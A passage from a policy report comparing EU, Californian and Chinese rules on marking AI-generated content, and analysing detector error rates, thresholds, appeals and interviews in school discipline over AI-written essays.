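| Free public test | Yes, but companies may restrict the one for plain text | Yes | Not required |
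| Accuracy | Reliable "as far as this is technically feasible"; no figure | No figure | No figure |
| Limit on using a result against a person | None in the marking rules | None in the marking rules | General ban on harming others through improper labelling |

### The EU's rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that machines can detect AI output as "artificially generated or manipulated". The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Cobalt. That extension has ended, but companies don't have to mark material that was in circulation before August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to another law firm, William Fry (2026).

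Article 50 of the EU AI Act puts no duty on students who write their homework with AI. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) give this as an example of personal use, which the Act exempts, though the chatbot's maker must still mark the text. Most novelists don't have to disclose AI use either. People who publish AI text professionally have to label it only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. The law therefore requires hidden marks in a lot of writing but doesn't require most writers to say they used AI.

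The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the practical details. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission says that companies which don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. Signatories promise to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens and to offer a free test for their watermarks. Because watermarks are less reliable in plain text, signatories may restrict that test to verified experts with a legitimate need. The experts it names include educational organisations, regulators, journalists and researchers, but not people accused of using AI. Signatories must also measure their error rates on content of different lengths and kinds, but the code sets no maximum rate and doesn't require them to publish the results.

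Signatories also agree not to sell tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. This might stop an AI company from selling a humanizer, although the company could call the same product a style editor. A humanizer that runs on a language model also generates text, so its maker would probably have to mark the output. An honest student who put her essay through a compliant humanizer to avoid being falsely flagged would add a watermark to it.

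The watermarking requirements do not cover detectors that judge text by its style. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider these detectors "mature enough" for companies to rely on under Article 50, but the article does not stop a university from buying one.

Other EU rules may offer an accused person some help. Data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, which could apply to a university that failed students on a score alone. The AI Act classes AI that detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests as high-risk, and institutions that use high-risk systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people. It is unclear whether a take-home essay is a test in this sense, or whether a watermark test, which may do little more than count words, is AI. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, as the Luxembourg business federation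 FEDIL notes, and the ones that might apply here now start in December 2027.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August. SB 1000, which amended it, took effect the day it became law, 30 September. The amendment removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers small providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act still doesn't require providers to mark text, so a company whose chatbot produces only text has no marking duties.

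Providers must put a hidden record in each picture, video or sound file. The record identifies the system and the time, and shows whether the system created or altered the file. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) exempts minor changes such as cropping, resizing and adjusting colour, so a crop alone should not leave the kind of record that led Meta to label real photographs "Made with AI". Providers must also let anyone check a file for the provider's records free of charge. SB 1000 renamed this service from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool looks for one company's record and can't assess whether a picture looks artificial. A provider that breaks the rules is liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

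Another Californian law, SB 947, comes closer to protecting people from a bad result. It bans employers from disciplining or dismissing staff solely on the output of an automated system. Employers who rely mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, notify the employee and, on request, describe the employee data they used, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The governor announced the law's signing in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The law covers discipline and dismissal, so it does not protect students, novelists or job applicants.

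China goes furthest in making AI use visible. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to add visible labels in many situations and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Caixin Global (2025) reports that text copied from Zhipu AI's chatbot now includes a disclaimer, but a student can easily delete it.

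Chinese platforms must also tell viewers that a post is suspected AI content when the file has no hidden label and the user has declared nothing, but the platform detects other traces of AI. The law can therefore turn an uncertain detection result into a public label. The rules offer only general protection against mistakes. They ban maliciously removing or forging labels, and damaging other people's rights through improper labelling, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. An artist whose hand-drawn picture was wrongly labelled might invoke the second ban, but it sets no maximum error rate for detectors.

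### Publishing error rates

A single error rate can hide large differences. In the audits by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas, Originality.ai erred far more often on short stories than on blog posts, and GPTZero erred more often on very short passages than on longer ones. Lawmakers could require companies to publish each tool version's false-positive rates by length, kind of text and group of writers. EU signatories already have to collect much of this data for their watermarks.

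Showing that a false positive rate is under 0.1% takes around 3,000 human texts with none falsely flagged, so showing it for ten groups of writers at three text lengths would take 90,000. If a regulator required only rates under 1%, 9,000 would be enough.

The case for publishing separate figures by group is weaker than in 2023, since recent audits of the best commercial tools have not found the bias against second-language writers that Liang and colleagues measured. Publishing false-positive rates might now do more good by reassuring people, because a student who overestimates the rate is harder to deter. But nobody seems to have tested whether published rates change what students believe. Publishing catch rates is riskier, because students who saw that a tool misses most short answers would know where they can safely cheat.

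### Matching the threshold to the penalty

Suppose a school wants 80% of its flags to be right before it asks students to discuss their essays, and 99% before it expels anyone. Call that required share q. As before, b is the share of essays written with AI and c is the share of those that the detector catches. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of correct flags gives the highest false-positive rate the school can accept:

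f ≤ bc(1 − q) / ((1 − b)q)

For a detector that catches 80% of AI essays, the limits are:

| Consequence of a flag | 30% of essays AI-made | 5% of essays AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (80% of flags right) | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| Expulsion (99% of flags right) | 0.35% | 0.04% |

Expulsion requires a false-positive rate about 25 times lower. OpenAI's text watermark test detects about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Even if every AI user in the class had used ChatGPT, the test at that setting would be accurate enough in either column to justify starting a conversation, but not an expulsion.

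A school can't always reach the stricter standard by raising the threshold. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, GPTZero's false-positive rate did not change with the threshold, and Originality.ai's fell only when it missed many more AI texts. A school may therefore need other evidence before expelling a student. A school also can't set a threshold without a score, and the EU code lets companies report only a verdict.

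Baumann and Friehe's laboratory game and Dench and Joyce's trial, where an email and a watch list were enough to deter cheating, suggest that lighter penalties may not weaken deterrence much. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' findings on stern warnings suggest the opposite. No experiment has varied the penalty for using AI, so the argument for milder penalties rests mostly on calculations about false accusations.

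### When the test finds no mark

The marking laws give another reason not to treat a test that finds no watermark as proof that a person wrote a text, because the EU code exempts passages of up to 200 tokens and California's law exempts all text. Accused people still offer negative results as a defence, as Newby's parents did.

Suppose a school accepts that defence and clears every flagged student whose essay has no watermark. Its detector flags 80% of AI essays and 5% of honest ones, and the watermark test wrongly matches 1% of honest essays. If the two tests err independently, an honest student's chance of being flagged and not cleared falls from 5% to 0.05%. At the watermark detection rates OpenAI reported, the chance is about 74% for a student who hands in ChatGPT's text unedited. It falls to about 14% if she first replaces a quarter of the words with synonyms, even if the detector flags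 her as often as before. A student who uses a chatbot without a watermark would almost always be cleared.

The rule would protect honest students very well, but it would also show other students how to cheat. Nobody has yet observed how students respond to such a rule, though cheating would take little extra work, and humanizers, which rewrite AI text to avoid detection, would do that work for them.

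With photographs, people may make the opposite mistake and distrust real ones. TechInformed reports that California's rules extend to camera makers from 2028. More real photographs should then carry a record of their origin, and editors who get used to those records may begin to distrust pictures without one, including those from older cameras.

### Corroboration and appeal

Schools could copy California's rule that a person must corroborate an automated result before an employer acts on it. The best support for this is the number of cases that Washington State University's hearing boards had to dismiss when the only evidence was a detector score.

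A human opinion is weak corroboration, however. In the earlier example, a department's detector flags 240 AI users and 70 honest students. If readers as accurate as the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study reviewed the flagged essays, they would confirm the accusations against 170 of the AI users and 23 of the honest students, so 88% of the remaining accusations would be right, up from 77%. This estimate is favourable, because readers and detectors will often be wrong about the same students, and a reader who has seen the score will probably lean towards it. A useful rule would specify which evidence counts, such as drafts or the student's answers to questions about her essay. It could also require someone who hasn't seen the score to assess that evidence.

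An appeal needs a decision-maker who took no part in the first ruling, and Newby did not get one. The EU code could help appellants establish the facts, because signatories must supply, on request, a digitally signed copy of a test result. The copy includes the time and a hash, which is a short code computed from the exact content tested. A student could use the hash to check whether the university tested the essay she submitted or some other version.

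There is little evidence on appeals. In theory, a working appeals process strengthens deterrence, but in practice appeal boards can't tell how often their decisions are correct.

### Who may run the test

Under the EU code, a university can get access to a text watermark test that the student it accuses can't run. Opening the test to everyone would end that imbalance, but it would also help people who want to remove the mark. They could edit until the test no longer detected it, whereas now they have to guess how much editing is enough.

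A student who used no AI gains little from testing her essay before she submits it, because a well-calibrated watermark test would rarely flag it. Testing helps her much more if she is accused. A reasonable compromise would let institutions run the test, but require them to give an accused student the signed result and let her have an independent body repeat it. ICML kept its hidden phrases secret during review but published how it had drawn them, so outsiders could calculate how unlikely a false match was.

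Public access is easier to justify for pictures, because artists accused online by strangers need a test they can run and show to others. California's tool will also let strangers check anyone they dislike, and the literary prizes showed how unevenly people choose whom to scan. The Caine Prize's consent rule doesn't bind those strangers. But searching for a deliberately planted record should produce far fewer false positives than guessing from pixels, so heavy scanning does less harm. This is an inference from how the tests work, because nobody has compared open and restricted access.

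### Should marking be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory marks and public tests mostly talk about deception. In Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, the organisation's Grace Gedye points to scammers who use deepfakes. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition praises the state's Act in similar terms.

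The best argument for requiring watermarks by law is that companies may be reluctant to adopt them alone. OpenAI's 2023 survey suggested that a company would lose users if it watermarked its text when its rivals did not, and a law removes that disadvantage. The law should also let anyone test for a watermark, because somebody who receives a fake video of her bank manager has no time to apply for expert status.

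The usual objection to compulsory marks is that the worst offenders will avoid them. The Commission's guidelines extend Article 50 to open-source systems, but people who run a model on their own computer can switch off its watermark. The marks would then mainly affect ordinary users, many of whom have done nothing wrong. This weakens the case for relying on marks to catch determined fraudsters, but it matters less in schools, where many students paste in whatever the most popular chatbot gives them.

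### Should schools and employers be allowed to use the marks?

California's legislature justified its Act by the need to combat disinformation, fraud and extortion. A lawmaker who took that purpose literally could reserve watermarks for tracing such content and bar schools and employers from using them to discipline people.

The main reason to limit the use of watermarks in discipline is that honest users may switch to unmarked chatbots or strip metadata to avoid awkward questions, which would leave fraud investigators with fewer marks to work with. Errors also do more harm in discipline. A fact-checker who wrongly calls a video fake can publish a correction, but a student who loses a year to a false accusation can't easily get it back.

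But a school that can't use marks will still suspect people, and will go back to relying on detectors and instinct. The marks are meant to prevent deception, and a student who submits a chatbot's essay as her own is deceiving someone. The evidence that discipline drives people away from marked tools is mostly anecdotal, so a complete ban on schools using the marks seems premature. A school could remove much of the reason to avoid marked tools by not penalising disclosed uses, such as translation.

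### Should schools stop checking the finished work?

Others would stop trying to judge whether finished texts were written with AI. The policy paper *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* expresses this idea in its title, and Washington State's Davis advised instructors to make parts of their assessments secure against AI. A student who writes in a supervised room has no chatbot to use, so nobody needs to guess afterwards whether she used one. Supervision works just as well against humanizers.

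Interviews could do some of the same work for essays written at home, but they take time and make mistakes too. Suppose an interview lasts 15 minutes and, as in the earlier illustration, clears nine in ten honest students and one in ten AI users. A department has 1,000 essays, 300 of them AI-made, and a detector that flags 80% of AI essays and 1% of honest ones. With a penalty of 100, it has these options:

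| Who gets an interview | Staff time | AI users caught | Honest students wrongly accused | Deterrence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 250 hours | 270 | 70 | 80 |
| 247 students chosen at random | 62 hours | 67 | 17 | 20 |
| The 247 students the detector flags | 62 hours | 216 | Fewer than 1 | 72 |

In this example, an accurate detector makes interviews fewer and fairer, because few honest students face one. But if AI users buy a humanizer that cuts their chance of being flagged from 80% to 30%, the limit in the last row falls to 27, not much better than choosing students at random. The 10% error rate for interviews is also invented, and an interviewer who knows that a detector flagged the student may be harder to convince.

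Students can forge process evidence with autotypers, and requiring it puts the burden of record-keeping on honest students. Supervised exams don't suit dissertations or online courses, and they favour people who write quickly in English. No university that has switched off its detector appears to have published figures on whether false accusations then fell.
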